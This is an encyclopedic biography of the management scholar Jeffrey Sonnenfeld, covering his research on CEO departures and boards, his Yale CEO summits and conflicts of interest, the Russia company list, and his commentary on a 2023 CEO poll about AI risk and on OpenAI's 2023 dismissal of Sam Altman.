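# Jeffrey Sonnenfeld: career, ideas about boards, and commentary on AI companies

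## Education and early career at Harvard and Emory, to 2000

Jeffrey Sonnenfeld, born in Philadelphia in 1954, is an American management scholar who studies chief executives and the boards that oversee them. He teaches at the Yale School of Management, where he is Senior Associate Dean for Leadership Studies. He founded the Chief Executive Leadership Institute (CELI), now at Yale, which brings chief executives together for private meetings and publishes research. He often comments in the press, and since 2023 some of his commentary has been about AI companies.

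Sonnenfeld trained in social science and business, not computing. People listen to his views on AI companies because several of the best-known disputes at those companies have been about who controls the company, who can dismiss its chief executive and what its directors owe to whom. He had worked on such questions for more than forty years before disputes at AI companies put them in the news. He also knows many chief executives personally, which gives him information other academics lack. It is also a reason to read him with some care, since some of the people he writes about attend his meetings.

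### Chief executives, boards and fiduciary duty

A chief executive runs a company from day to day, chooses its senior managers and proposes its strategy. The board of directors oversees the company, and appoints and can remove the chief executive. In an ordinary business, the shareholders elect the directors. Most directors have other occupations, meet only several times a year and depend on the chief executive for much of what they know about the business. At many American companies the chief executive also chairs the board, and so leads the group that is supposed to judge the chief executive's work. Corporate governance is the set of rules, people and habits that direct a company and hold its managers to account.

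Boards exist because the owners of a large company are too many and too scattered to manage it themselves. The owners hire managers, who can pursue their own interests even when these differ from the owners'. In Fortune magazine, Margaret Blair, an economist at the Brookings Institution, called this "a classic agent-principal problem," in which the manager is the agent and the owners are the principals.

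Directors and officers have a legal duty, called fiduciary duty, to act loyally and carefully for the company and those it serves. Directors may not use their position for private gain at the company's expense, and they must inform themselves before they decide. American courts seldom second-guess a decision that directors made honestly and on adequate information, so the duty concerns how a board decides more than how the decision turns out. Directors of a business must act chiefly in the shareholders' interests, while directors of a non-profit must serve its stated purpose.

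### Harvard, 1972 to 1989

Sonnenfeld entered Harvard in 1972 intending to become a doctor. The fullest account of why he changed his mind is Korn Ferry's *CEO Master Class* (2011), an admiring magazine profile that relies heavily on Sonnenfeld and his friends. Jay Lorsch's course on human behaviour in organisations drew him away from medicine, as did a part-time job as a courier at Massachusetts General Hospital. The pride each hospital unit took in its work persuaded him that "maybe there really was something to this leadership stuff." Lorsch introduced him to Paul Lawrence, a pioneer in the study of how people act inside organisations (organisational behaviour), who later became his mentor.

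Sonnenfeld stayed at Harvard for a doctorate in social science and took an MBA at the same time. For part of his research, he studied companies ethnographically, working for extended periods at United Parcel Service and IBM with managerial duties. He joined the Harvard Business School faculty at 26. Glenn (1997), in *Sonnenfeld named dean of DuPree School of Management*, lists his Harvard degrees as a BA, an MBA and a PhD, and says he was on the faculty from 1980 to 1989.

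Sonnenfeld's early publications are more closely related to his later subject than their titles suggest. "Why do companies succumb to price fixing?", written with Lawrence, appeared in the *Harvard Business Review* in 1978, two years before his faculty appointment. Price fixing, an agreement among competitors to keep prices up, is a crime in the United States. Sonnenfeld and Lawrence examined what it was about a company that led its managers to fix prices, and later scholars of corruption cite the article as a study of organisations rather than individual wrongdoers. *Corporate Views of the Public Interest* (1981) dealt with how companies understand the public's demands on them, using the forest products industry as its case.

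In *Managing Career Systems* (1984), Sonnenfeld turned to how managers rise, and so to who ends up in charge. He took this further in a 1988 article with Maury Peiperl, "Staffing Policy as a Strategic Response", which sorts companies into four types by whether they fill senior jobs from inside or outside and whether they reward individual or group contributions. His other work of the 1980s, in the publication list at Academic Influence's *Jeffrey Sonnenfeld*, includes a paper on the Hawthorne studies, the factory experiments of the 1920s and 1930s on what affects workers' output. By then, though, his main project was about the end of top executives' careers.

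### The Hero's Farewell

*Heroes in collision* (Sonnenfeld, 1986) described a large research project on 200 retiring leaders. Sonnenfeld undertook it because little was known about how leaders leave, though he thought the way they leave can matter as much as anything they did in office. His book *The Hero's Farewell: What Happens When CEOs Retire* followed in 1988. According to the publisher's description carried by the bookseller Menrva Books, it drew on interviews with fifty prominent retired chief executives and a survey of 300 other top managers. The interviewees included Edwin Land of Polaroid, David Rockefeller of Chase Manhattan and Thomas Watson Jr of IBM. The 1986 figure of 200 matches neither number and seems to describe an earlier stage of the project.

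Sonnenfeld argued that rich and successful chief executives in their sixties find it hard to stop work because they come to think of themselves as heroes, and the public encourages them. He returned to the argument in *Steve Jobs' Immortal Quest and the Heroic Persona* (Sonnenfeld, 2013), with examples from the book and from later years. He described a business folk hero as someone who has common origins, has recovered from a crushing setback, has championed a transforming technology, promotes his own legend and has some vision for society at large. Such a person faces two barriers to leaving. One is heroic stature, the identity that comes with the position and is lost on giving it up. The other is heroic mission, the belief that one has a unique contribution to make and that it will outlast one's death. A leader who believes this will never find the work complete. Here Sonnenfeld drew on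 psychoanalytic writers, among them Ernest Becker, who held that people seek a kind of immortality through their work.

Each of the two barriers can be high or low, which gives four styles of departure. Monarchs score high on both and ambassadors low on both. Generals and governors score high on only one. Generals are strongly attached to the role of leader, while governors can give up the role and put their energy into something else. Publishers Weekly's review of *The Hero's Farewell* (1988) gives one example of each type from the book, and the later examples below come from Sonnenfeld's 2013 essay.

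| Type | Manner of leaving | Example from the 1988 book | Later examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| Monarch | Dies in office or falls to a revolt | Edwin Land, Polaroid | Walt Disney; Steve Jobs, Apple |
| General | Leaves reluctantly and plots a return | William Paley, CBS | Howard Schultz, Starbucks; Michael Dell, Dell |
| Ambassador | Leaves gracefully and keeps close ties | Thomas Watson Jr, IBM | Gordon Moore and Robert Noyce, Intel |
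| Governor | Serves a limited term, then takes up other work | Reginald Jones, General Electric | Jack Welch, General Electric; Meg Whitman, eBay |

Fortune (2015) gives two examples of monarchs. William Black ran the Chock full o'Nuts café chain for sixty years, the last two from a hospital bed, and the partners of the Boston Consulting Group overthrew its founder, Bruce Henderson, while he was away on a client's business. According to the same article, monarchs matter to a board because they often get rid of threatening successors before the directors notice, and the directors then depend on them even more.

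Directors therefore need to handle each type differently. In Chief Executive's *The Patterns of Parting Patriarchs*, Sonnenfeld advised boards under a monarch to protect good internal candidates. A general may be the only person with the authority to make a painful change, as he thought Schultz was at Starbucks, but may also exaggerate a crisis as a pretext for coming back. Ambassadors can mentor successors they have trained. With P. L. Spence, he applied the same types to family firms in a 1989 article, which business schools still use. For example, CFB E-zine's *Academic Insight* (2017), from Dublin City University, invites owners to recognise themselves in one of the four types.

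The *Publishers Weekly* reviewer called the book "a useful analysis" of a neglected subject. The bookseller Hugendubel reproduces warmer praise from the *Philadelphia Inquirer* and the *Miami Herald*, but those extracts are advertising and are unlikely to include criticism.

The method has weaknesses. Interviews with retired chief executives cannot include the monarchs who died in office, so the evidence for that type must be partly second-hand. Retired executives also have reason to remember their own departures as graceful. And the types are easier to apply after a departure than before it. In 2013 Sonnenfeld discussed Warren Buffett of Berkshire Hathaway among the monarchs, as a man in no hurry to leave at eighty. Buffett gave up the chief executive's post at the end of 2025 but stayed on as chair, as an ambassador would, so a board that had relied on the monarch label would have prepared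 for the wrong kind of departure.

Later research complicates Sonnenfeld's view that the ambassador is the healthiest style of departure when a company wants continuity. His model case is Intel, where Moore and Noyce held the title of chairman while Andy Grove ran the company. Quigley and Hambrick (2012) studied chief executives who stay on as chair. They cite *The Hero's Farewell* for one reason this happens, which is that predecessors are psychologically reluctant to leave. They found that past performance explains little of it, since chief executives with the best stock returns were only 10 percent more likely to stay than those with the worst. *Successor CEOs bring more change with predecessors out of the picture*, a Boston College research brief on the same arrangement, reports that a predecessor in the chair obstructs organisational change and limits large movements in performance,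 whether up or down. A company that is doing well may want exactly that, so the finding does not refute Sonnenfeld. But a graceful exit for the old leader can constrain the new one, and a board has to decide which matters more to it.

### The first CEO programmes and the move to Emory

The research gave Sonnenfeld access to chief executives, and near the end of his Harvard years he proposed bringing them together to learn from one another. He ran a prototype in 1987 and 1988. John McArthur, the dean of the business school, was sceptical but let him hold the first gathering at the dean's house. The guests included Bill Marriott of the hotel company and Ken Olsen of Digital Equipment. According to Korn Ferry, McArthur concluded that chief executives "only hear themselves" after one guest would not stop talking and others got up to leave.

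Emory University in Atlanta offered Sonnenfeld a tenured professorship and $7 million to start an institute, and he moved there in 1989. The money never came, and he raised his own. At Emory he directed the Center for Leadership and Career Studies, whose main product was a seminar for chief executives.

The journalist Philip Weiss, a Harvard classmate of Sonnenfeld's, wrote in *Dreyfus II?* (1999) that these events lasted a day and were off the record. Executives such as Ted Turner, Michael Dell and Steve Case of America Online paid to attend, partly because they could make deals in the hallway. Sonnenfeld did not allow speeches, and if a guest took out notes, he would walk up and tear them in two. Rivals talked more freely than they would have in public, and he was good at finding where two people who seemed to agree actually differed. The conferences raised millions of dollars for Emory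 and gave its business school a national profile. They also irritated some colleagues, who thought he was promoting himself. In 1997 he sought the deanship of the school but did not get it. That autumn Georgia Tech, across the city, named him dean of its management school from January 1998.

Sonnenfeld never took up the post at Georgia Tech. On 1 December 1997 Emory's campus police told him that a videotape showed him vandalising the business school's new building, and that he could resign or face arrest. He denied the charge and resigned. Emory's president, William Chace, informed Georgia Tech, which dropped the appointment. Georgia Tech's *Tech elects not to submit Sonnenfeld nomination to Board of Regents* (1997) attributed the decision to "personal and medical reasons". Reporters whom Emory let into the building found scratches on doors and a table, according to InfluenceWatch, a partisan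 website that drew on the *Wall Street Journal*. In *The End Of The Affair*, Colvin (2000), who disclosed that he was Sonnenfeld's friend, wrote that the tape showed no damage and that Chace had conceded this under oath. Sonnenfeld sued. In a joint statement of 17 July 2000, printed in Emory Report's *Emory settles Sonnenfeld case* (2000), the university withdrew its accusations of vandalism and Sonnenfeld withdrew his against the university. The parties did not disclose the settlement sum.

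The dispute left the programme for chief executives without a university, which is one reason why accounts of CELI's origin disagree. Some writers date it from the Harvard prototype of 1987–88, others from Emory in 1989 or from Yale. Sonnenfeld tried the idea at Harvard, made it a regular programme at Emory, and kept it going as an independent institute after he resigned. In 1999 Weiss found him running it from space at an Internet company. It moved to Yale in 2000, about twelve years after the meetings began.

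Claims that CELI was the first of its kind need more caution. The Conference Board's *Jeffrey Sonnenfeld*, a promotional biography, calls it the world's first school for serving chief executives, and also credits him with a decade at Emory, where he spent just over eight years. Korn Ferry's profile says his gatherings predate almost all comparable events, even those of the World Economic Forum, which has met at Davos since 1971. Sonnenfeld's meetings were distinguished more by their format than by their date. They had no press reports or prepared remarks, and the moderator studied the guests beforehand.

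## Yale, the CEO summits and a theory of boards, from 2000

### How the summits work

Sonnenfeld expanded the format he had developed at Emory. In December 2024 about 200 people came to a Manhattan ballroom for a two-day CEO summit. They included the heads of IBM, Merck and Nordstrom, along with federal officials, economists, academics and journalists, according to *The go-to guy for CEOs*, Spark's friendly profile of Sonnenfeld in Yale's alumni magazine. CELI chooses whom to invite and also runs day-long meetings for mayors and for university presidents.

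On the second day Sonnenfeld led a seven-hour session in which he called on people by name. He played an old Pan Am advertisement and a comedy sketch about airline charges, showed figures for American Airlines' rising share price, and asked its chief executive, Robert Isom, how he had done it. Then he turned to the head of Booking Holdings, which sells travel online. Guests can expect questions about their companies' setbacks as well as their successes.

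The off-the-record rule from Emory still applies. Journalists may attend if they accept it, and Korn Ferry names Geoff Colvin of *Fortune* and Andrew Ross Sorkin of the *New York Times* among those who have. But Sonnenfeld publicly describes the general mood and main conclusions. He also polls guests through devices at their seats, and the day after the 2024 summit he gave the results on CNBC. In March 2025, guests at another meeting said they would speak out against President Trump's policies if the stock market fell by 20 percent. When it had fallen by 16 percent, Sonnenfeld told the *Wall Street Journal* that they were "perilously close to hitting that tripwire."

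Such results are the opinions of people who accepted an invitation from Sonnenfeld, some of whom do not run companies. The press often treats them as the opinion of American chief executives, as it did with a 2023 poll on AI. Such a poll can show that a worry exists among powerful people, but not how common it is.

CELI had held 62 summits by June 2010. *Reinvention and Global Leadership at the 2014 Yale CEO Summit* (2014), an attendee's account, puts the total at 80 by December 2014, and the 100th took place in New York in December 2019. That pace fits the four meetings a year that Korn Ferry describes. But the 150th came only five years after the 100th, a rate of ten a year, while Spark reports six. CELI may have started to include shorter or online meetings in its count during the pandemic.

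Korn Ferry reported that the summits brought the Yale School of Management up to $12 million a year, but gave no breakdown of who paid it. Sonnenfeld told Spark that the meetings are "completely non-commercial", apparently meaning that guests may not use them to sell things. CELI also gives the Legend of Leadership and Lifetime of Leadership awards. Recipients include Colin Powell, Mary Barra of General Motors, Bernie Marcus of Home Depot and Jamie Dimon of JPMorgan Chase.

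### Access and conflicts of interest

Sonnenfeld can ask a sitting chief executive, in front of rivals, why a merger failed, which few scholars can do. He also hears about boardroom quarrels that company documents leave out, but other scholars cannot check what he learns this way, and he depends on the goodwill of people he may need to criticise. Bob Diamond, a former head of Barclays, has been to more than thirty summits and praises Sonnenfeld in Spark's profile. Diamond now runs Atlas Merchant Capital, an investment firm with which Sonnenfeld has a paid or formal connection. Lennar's *Notice of Annual Meeting & Proxy Statement* (2026) lists Atlas among his boards, while the National Association of Corporate Directors calls him a senior adviser there.

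Sonnenfeld's main directorship is at Lennar, one of the largest American housebuilders. He has been on its board since 2005 and chairs its nominating and governance committee. For the 2025 financial year, Lennar reported $433,473 in compensation for him, of which $113,517 was dividends on pay he had deferred in earlier years. The value of that deferred pay rises and falls with Lennar's share price. He was one of nine candidates for nine seats in the shareholder vote on 8 April 2026, according to a company filing carried by Boardroom Alpha (2026). He is also a director of the stock exchange IEX and of Connecticut Innovations, the state's investment fund.

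The Connecticut Forum's 2006 biography of Sonnenfeld names JPMorgan Chase, General Electric, United Parcel Service (UPS) and American Airlines among his clients. AAE Speakers' *Jeffrey A. Sonnenfeld*, a booking agency's page, lists his speaking fee as $50,000 to $100,000. Business school professors commonly take such work, and it doesn't prove that he has slanted an opinion, but it is a reason to check whether a company he praises has paid him.

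### "What Makes Great Boards Great"

Between late 2001 and mid-2002, the energy trader Enron and the telephone company WorldCom collapsed amid accounting fraud, and scandals broke at Tyco and Adelphia. Many people blamed weak boards and called for stricter rules. In his *Harvard Business Review* article *What Makes Great Boards Great*, Sonnenfeld (2002) replied that most of the failed boards had already followed the usual rules. He went through the rules one at a time, comparing the companies at the top and bottom of *Fortune*'s 2001 most-admired list and adding examples from the scandals.

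| Formal standard | Sonnenfeld's evidence against relying on it |
|---|---|
| Directors attend meetings | Attendance was much the same at the most- and least-admired companies |
| Directors own shares | All but one of Enron's directors held large stakes, and some bought more as the price collapsed |
| Directors understand finance | Enron's board included an accounting professor and a former head of a federal markets regulator |
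| Few directors are managers | Enron had only two insiders, while Home Depot at one time had five on a board of 11 |
| The board has an audit committee | In a survey of 5,000 boards, 99 percent had one; Enron's agreed to suspend the company's conflict-of-interest rules |

Sonnenfeld reasoned that if good and bad boards look alike on paper, the difference must lie in how directors treat one another. He described a cycle in which directors who respect one another come to trust one another, and so share awkward information. Once they all have the same information, they can challenge one another's conclusions sensibly, and after doing this enough they learn to change their minds.

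The cycle can break at any point. A chief executive who does not trust the board may send directors a report the size of a phone book the night before a meeting, with the bad news in a footnote. Enron's chief executive never told the board that an employee, Sherron Watkins, had raised serious questions about the accounts. Directors who feel they are not getting enough information may start going to managers behind the chief executive's back, or split into factions. Sonnenfeld recommends sending papers early, giving directors access to staff, separating political allies when assigning work, and surveying directors anonymously.

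Sonnenfeld thought open dissent might matter most. At Medtronic, which makes medical devices, one director opposed buying a drug-delivery company and argued so well that the board dropped a deal it had nearly agreed on. In Sonnenfeld's experience, most boards make dissenters uncomfortable. One well-known company told a prospective director that new members were expected to stay silent for their first year. He replied that he would see them in a year, and he did not get the seat.

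Directors should also change roles. Someone who always makes peace should sometimes argue the opposing case, and someone who dislikes detail should study one business closely. Otherwise colleagues learn to discount what each person says. Individual accountability is meant to stop directors from leaving the work to others, as Enron's directors seem to have done when they deferred to the financial experts among them. Home Depot required its directors to visit at least eight stores outside their home states between meetings. Boards should also review their own performance. In a 2001 survey of 200 chief executives who sat on other companies' boards, 63 percent said those boards had never done so.

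The first half of the argument is stronger than the second. Sonnenfeld showed that a board can meet every formal standard and still fail, but not that the standards are useless. When 99 percent of boards have an audit committee, comparing them reveals almost nothing about what happens without one, and he conceded at the end that the rules had helped companies avoid problems. His evidence for the social explanation consists mostly of stories from directors of successful companies, who naturally remember their arguments as productive. He had also done research at UPS, his model of trust, and by 2006 it was a past client. Admiration is a poor measure of governance too, since executives in the same Fortune survey had voted Enron the most innovative company in America six years running.

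### The JPMorgan dispute

In 2013 JPMorgan Chase shareholders voted on whether to remove Jamie Dimon, who was also chief executive, as chair of the board. The year before, the bank had lost more than $6 billion on trades by its London office in the "London Whale" affair. The proposal's supporters argued that an independent chair would have watched management more closely.

Sonnenfeld opposed the change in "The Jamie Dimon Witch Hunt", a column for the *New York Times* that May. He wrote that separating the two roles was "no panacea that ensures good economic results or good governance." Two days later, in a letter to shareholders, the bank's directors Raymond and Weldon (2013) quoted his point that Enron and WorldCom had separated the roles before they collapsed. They also cited research by Matthew Semadeni and Ryan Krause, which Sonnenfeld had used, as evidence that separation harmed companies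 that were doing well.

Enron is a bad example for this purpose, and WorldCom is a better one. Kenneth Lay was both chairman and CEO of Enron for some fifteen years. He gave up the CEO post in February 2001 and took it back that August, months before the bankruptcy. Sonnenfeld's 2002 article refers to Enron's "chairman and CEO" as one person when describing how information about Watkins was kept from the board.

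The research was thinner than the bank suggested in its letter. Bloxham (2013), in *J.P. Morgan’s doubtful Dimon defense*, found that the result on separation rested on 29 cases from 2003 to 2005. The research compared shareholder returns in the calendar year of the split with returns in the next, and companies tend to do worse after an unusually good year anyway. Krause told Bloxham that this was "not settled analysis." Sonnenfeld has more support from Aiyesha Dey's finding, reported by HuffPost, that companies tended to perform relatively poorly after shareholders forced them to divide the roles.

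James O'Toole, who directed a centre for ethical leadership at the University of Southern California, accepted Sonnenfeld's point about performance but thought it irrelevant. He argued in strategy+business' *Jamie Dimon’s Dual Role and the Threat of Absolute Power* that no single factor explains a company's profits, so nobody should expect the choice of chair to explain them. He compared a separate chair to a car's emergency brake. A driver may never need it, and it may not work, but it would be reckless to drive without one. Krause later gave this view some support in American Banker's *This bank governance reform idea failed before. Will now be different?*, saying there is some evidence of less wrongdoing at companies with a separate chair.

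O'Toole has the better argument, partly because of what Sonnenfeld had written in 2002. If a board fails when its chief executive controls what directors know, it helps to have someone else set the agenda and decide what papers they receive. Bloxham pointed out that Sonnenfeld made nearly this point himself in 2013, when he complained in Fortune that chief executives manage their boards by burying them in data. Sonnenfeld could answer that an independent chair whom the chief executive dislikes may learn even less, and that a strong lead director can do the same job. JPMorgan had one, called the presiding director, who could approve agendas and call meetings of the independent directors, but the London losses still happened.

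The proposal won only 32.2 percent of votes in the preliminary count, according to Better Markets' *Return of the king* (2013). JPMorgan was still resisting an independent chair in May 2026, according to Boardroom Alpha's *JPMorgan Chase & Co — Additional Proxy Materials (DEFA14A)* (2026). Dimon had been a guest at Sonnenfeld's summits, and his bank had been a client. In June 2025, Sonnenfeld and Stephen Henriques, a CELI researcher, wrote a Fortune column that suggested Dimon as a possible candidate for president.

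Lennar's board is an awkward case for a governance scholar. Stuart Miller is both executive chairman and chief executive, and one of the company's two share classes carries ten votes per share. In 2026 the board asked shareholders to reject a proposal for equal voting rights. According to a shareholder letter published by ICCR (2026), a coalition of investors, it was "past due" to replace Sonnenfeld after 21 years. He doesn't object to long service in principle, since he argued in 2002 that older directors are often an asset. But he chairs the committee responsible for governance at a company where outside shareholders have little power to remove anyone.

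### Firing Back

Sonnenfeld and Andrew Ward, who had studied at Emory, published *Firing Back* in 2007, as a book and as an article in the *Harvard Business Review*. It is about how leaders recover after losing their posts, as Sonnenfeld himself had to ten years earlier. They looked at 450 changes of chief executive at large listed companies between 1988 and 1992. Of the chief executives whose boards had forced them out, 35 percent were back in an active executive role within two years, 22 percent took only advisory work, and 43 percent had in effect ended their careers. The 35 percent includes any executive role, so probably fewer became chief executive again.

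Sonnenfeld and Ward set out five steps to recovery. A dismissed leader first decides whether to fight the dismissal, because a fight can repair a reputation or prolong the story. The second step is to recruit others to help, and acquaintances are often more useful than close friends. The third is to win back a public reputation by explaining what happened, or by showing real remorse if the facts are damning. The fourth is to prove that one still has the old ability, usually by doing something difficult, and the fifth is to find a new mission. The third and fifth steps address the losses of stature and mission that Sonnenfeld had described in *The Hero's Farewell*.

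Bernie Marcus is their main example. After the hardware chain Handy Dan fired him, he chose not to spend years in court, raised money through people he knew, and co-founded Home Depot. Dimon, whom Citigroup pushed out in 1998, is another. The steps are sensible advice, but the figures do not show whether they work. Finding out would require identifying dismissed executives who followed the steps and failed, and such people seldom appear in books or at summits.

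### The Russia list and political influence

Spark estimates that Sonnenfeld publishes about 100 opinion pieces in a typical year, alone or with colleagues. He also appears often on business television. In 2020 he drafted a statement in which 45 chief executives accepted the result of the presidential election. CELI's list of companies in Russia had a wider effect than any of this work and drew the most serious criticism.

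Days after Russia invaded Ukraine in February 2022, Sonnenfeld and a team of students and researchers began publishing what large companies were doing about their Russian business. They soon graded each company: A for withdrawing, B for suspending nearly all operations while keeping the option to return, C for cutting back some activities, D for only postponing new investment, and F for carrying on as before. The grades gave journalists, customers and employees a simple way to challenge a company, and some companies changed course after a bad grade. It is hard to say how many would have done so anyway, since sanctions and payment difficulties were also pushing companies to pull back.

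A year into the war, CELI reported that "over 1,000 companies have curtailed operations in Russia", a figure quoted in Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *Two scientific groups clash over methodology behind exodus of Western companies*. Two economists in Switzerland, Evenett and Pisani (2022), got a very different result in *Less than Nine Percent of Western Firms Have Divested from Russia*. They started with the 1,404 EU and G7 companies that owned 2,405 active subsidiaries in Russia when the war began, according to The Moscow Times' *Only 8.5% of Western Firms Have Left Russia* (2023). By late November 2022, 120 of these companies, or 8.5 percent, had sold or otherwise given up at least one subsidiary. American companies had divested more than European ones, though University of St. Gallen (2023) researchers still put the share of American subsidiaries fully divested below 18 percent.

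Sonnenfeld objected that the Swiss sample treated as Western many Russian-owned companies that were merely registered in Europe. If there were enough of them, they would pull the percentage down, because their owners had little reason to leave. But most of the gap comes from what each side counted. CELI included companies that had stopped trading but kept their property, such as a carmaker that shut its Russian factory and waited, and Evenett and Pisani did not.

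CELI's count is a reasonable guide to immediate pressure on Russia, since a suspension deprives the country of goods and wages at once. Evenett and Pisani's measure is better for judging whether Western businesses had cut their ties, because a company that still owns its factory can go back. CELI's count is misleading when people use it to judge that. Sonnenfeld's biography in Lennar's 2026 proxy statement credits him with helping to bring about "historic exits from Russia of over 1,000+ global businesses", though many of those businesses had only suspended or reduced their work there. The same biography says that *BusinessWeek* "recently" named him among the ten most influential business professors, which the magazine did in 2007.

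Sonnenfeld has also informally advised presidents and candidates of both parties, including Bill Clinton, Joe Biden and Donald Trump. Accounts of this advice come mostly from Sonnenfeld and from institutions that employ or honour him, and they seldom include what he advised or whether anyone acted on it. He has known Trump for many years and has often criticised him in print. In 2026 he published *Trump's Ten Commandments*, a book about Trump's leadership methods.

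## First comments on AI companies, 2023 to 2025

### A poll about the end of humanity

In June 2023, seven months after OpenAI released ChatGPT, CELI asked the guests at an online CEO summit whether AI could destroy humanity. The 119 chief executives who answered included the heads of Walmart, Coca-Cola, Xerox and Zoom. Eight percent thought AI could do so in five years and 34 percent in ten, while 58 percent said it could never happen and that they were "not worried". Matt Egan of CNN reported the results in *42% of CEOs say AI could destroy humanity*, a headline that combines the first two groups, about 50 people.

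Those 50 said that AI could destroy humanity, not that it was likely to, so someone who saw a one-in-a-thousand chance might have given the same answer as someone who expected disaster. The three figures add up to 100 percent, so no guests were counted as unsure or as fearing a danger more than ten years away. A second question makes the first harder to interpret, because 58 percent also said that the potential catastrophe was not overstated. If the same people answered both, at least 16 percent said both that AI could never destroy humanity and that the potential catastrophe was not overstated. They may have had smaller catastrophes in mind.

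About 200 chief executives attended, so roughly four in ten gave no answer. Even a perfect sample would have shown only what chief executives thought about AI's dangers, and specialists disagreed about how serious those were. Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of the methods behind modern AI, warned that it might take control from people. Yann LeCun, then chief AI scientist at Meta, called the idea of a grave threat "preposterously ridiculous".

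Sonnenfeld told CNN that the survey's findings were "pretty dark and alarming". Two weeks later, in *True believers, profiteers, and curious creators*, Sonnenfeld, Romer and colleagues (2023) complained that most coverage had "seized upon these alarmist concerns". His co-authors were the economists Paul Romer and Dirk Bergemann and CELI's director of research, Steven Tian. The survey did include less alarming results: 87 percent of respondents said the opportunity in AI was not overstated, 71 percent thought their own companies were investing too little in it, and a majority doubted that it would change life more than the internet or the car had. But CNN had the results as an exclusive, along with Sonnenfeld's comment, so he had helped create the alarmist coverage.

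Sonnenfeld and Tian (2023) had already published a calmer account of the summit, *Speculative headlines about artificial intelligence are missing the point*, which collected guests' examples of practical uses of AI. Xerox's chief executive said AI had cut technicians' visits to customers by more than 40 percent, and Allstate's said the insurer used it to set prices and detect fraud. Robert Bradway, head of the drug company Amgen, valued it for ruling out unpromising molecules early, but thought a computer that found a new biological pathway by itself was "still fantasy". The executives were describing their own companies to Sonnenfeld, their host, and he and Tian did not test their claims in the column.

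Sonnenfeld explained the wider disagreement by sorting people into five camps.

| Camp | Attitude to AI | Examples in the column | The column's criticism |
|---|---|---|---|
| Euphoric true believers | It will do great good and little harm | LeCun; the investor Marc Andreessen | They may overestimate their own technology |
| Commercial profiteers | It is a chance to make money quickly | Start-ups without a coherent product | They sell hype and may crowd out better companies |
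| Curious creators | It can solve particular problems | Large companies adopting AI | Like Robert Oppenheimer before the atomic bomb, they may think about consequences too late |
| Alarmist activists | It is dangerous and needs strict limits | Hinton; Sam Altman, chief executive of OpenAI | Alarm also attracts attention and investment |
| Global governistas | It needs shared rules or guidelines | Senator Richard Blumenthal; the economist Lawrence Summers | Self-regulation tends to protect established companies |

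Sonnenfeld based the camps on his reading of the public debate, not on the poll, so nobody knows how many chief executives belong to each. They also overlap. Altman counts as an alarmist because he signed a statement comparing the risk of extinction from AI with that of nuclear war, but he was also selling the best-known AI product. The four types in *The Hero's Farewell* are at least based on two stated dimensions, whereas the camps mix what people believe about AI with why they might say it. Sonnenfeld and his co-authors suspect that talk of extinction helps AI companies raise money, which may well be true but doesn't show whether the warnings are right.

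They also doubted that AI would make the "bold inferential leaps" of scientists and other original thinkers, but by July 2026 AI had solved the Jacobian conjecture, which mathematicians had failed to solve for generations.

### OpenAI dismisses Sam Altman

OpenAI began in 2015 as a non-profit. Its stated mission is to ensure that artificial general intelligence, meaning AI that is generally smarter than humans, benefits everyone. It later set up a profit-making company to raise money, and Microsoft invested $13 billion. The non-profit's board controlled both organisations, and the investors had no seats on it. NEDonBoard, a British body for company directors, quotes OpenAI's description of its structure, under which the non-profit's "principal beneficiary is humanity, not OpenAI investors". The directors' fiduciary duty was therefore to the mission, even if serving it cost the investors money.

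In November 2023 OpenAI's board had six members. Three of them, Altman, the chair Greg Brockman and the chief scientist Ilya Sutskever, ran the company. The outsiders were Adam D'Angelo, who ran the website Quora; the entrepreneur Tasha McCauley; and Helen Toner, a researcher at Georgetown University. Sutskever and the outsiders voted to dismiss Altman. In a statement on 17 November, the board wrote that he "was not consistently candid in his communications" and that this had hindered it in doing its job (copied in Michael Tsai, *Altman and Brockman Out at OpenAI*, 2023).

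More than 700 of about 770 employees then threatened to follow Altman to Microsoft, according to the Chinese news site iFeng (2026), citing Bloomberg. Mira Murati, whom the directors had named interim chief executive, worked to bring him back, and he returned within five days. Wade and Bach (2023) reported that Sutskever, who had changed sides, lost his board seat along with Toner and McCauley. D'Angelo stayed on the board. Summers and Bret Taylor, a former co-chief executive of the software company Salesforce, joined it, according to Gordon (2023).

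OpenAI hired the law firm WilmerHale to review the affair, and in March 2024 it published a summary of the findings but not the full report. According to the summary, the lawyers blamed a loss of trust between Altman and the old board, and concluded that the directors had acted within their discretion but that Altman's conduct did not require them to remove him. Altman rejoined the board that month with three new directors, according to Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes a newsletter on AI.

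### Sonnenfeld's view of the dismissal

Sonnenfeld specialises in boards, but his columns that winter were about organisations other than OpenAI. Going by *Fortune*'s list of his articles, he wrote about failures by Harvard's board, a fight for seats on Disney's board and the troubles at Boeing. On 20 November, at the height of the OpenAI dispute, he and Tian published a piece about a Middle East peace meeting at Yale. He may have discussed OpenAI on television.

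In January 2024 Sonnenfeld and Tian (2024) reviewed the past year's chief executives in *Biggest CEO successes and setbacks* and left Altman out. They mentioned Taylor, by then chair of OpenAI's board, only to criticise a purchase he had championed at Salesforce. They ranked Pat Gelsinger of Intel among the three best, partly for Intel's AI chips, and called his turnaround "real and tangible". Intel's board forced him out in December 2024, which reflects badly on their judgement of technology companies.

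Ram Charan, another adviser to boards, called the OpenAI affair "a failure of governance" in *The Real Lessons of OpenAI Are About Talent*. Sonnenfeld's own account is a single sentence in a *Fortune* column of 23 November 2026, three years after the event. In *Nvidia's board ousted Jensen Huang for a "lack of candor"*, Sonnenfeld, Henriques and Tian (2026) wrote that Sam Altman's dismissal sparked "an employee uprising that restored him within days" and drove out most of the directors responsible.

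The sentence does not judge the board, but its place in the column implies a favourable view of Altman. It appears in a passage on founders who "earned a second act", beside Steve Jobs, whom Apple took back after twelve years. The column then separately discusses chief executives who lost their posts through misconduct or dishonesty. Yet OpenAI's directors had dismissed Altman for a lack of candour, which is close to an accusation of dishonesty. Grouping him with Jobs makes sense only if the charge was mistaken or too minor to matter, and the column gives no reason to think either. The staff's loyalty is not such a reason, since most employees had no way of knowing what Altman had told the board.

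### Judging OpenAI's old board

Critics and defenders of the old board have often argued about different questions. Whether it had the right to dismiss Altman is separate from whether its reasons were good and whether it was competent.

OpenAI's board had the right to remove its chief executive, because four of its six directors made a majority and no investor or employee had a vote. Ann Skeet, of the Markkula Center for Applied Ethics, went further in *OpenAI's Board Might Have Been Dysfunctional–but They Made the Right Choice*. She argued that directors of a non-profit have cause to act if they believe the chief executive is not fulfilling its mission, and that developing AI slowly could be a legitimate aim even if investors disliked it.

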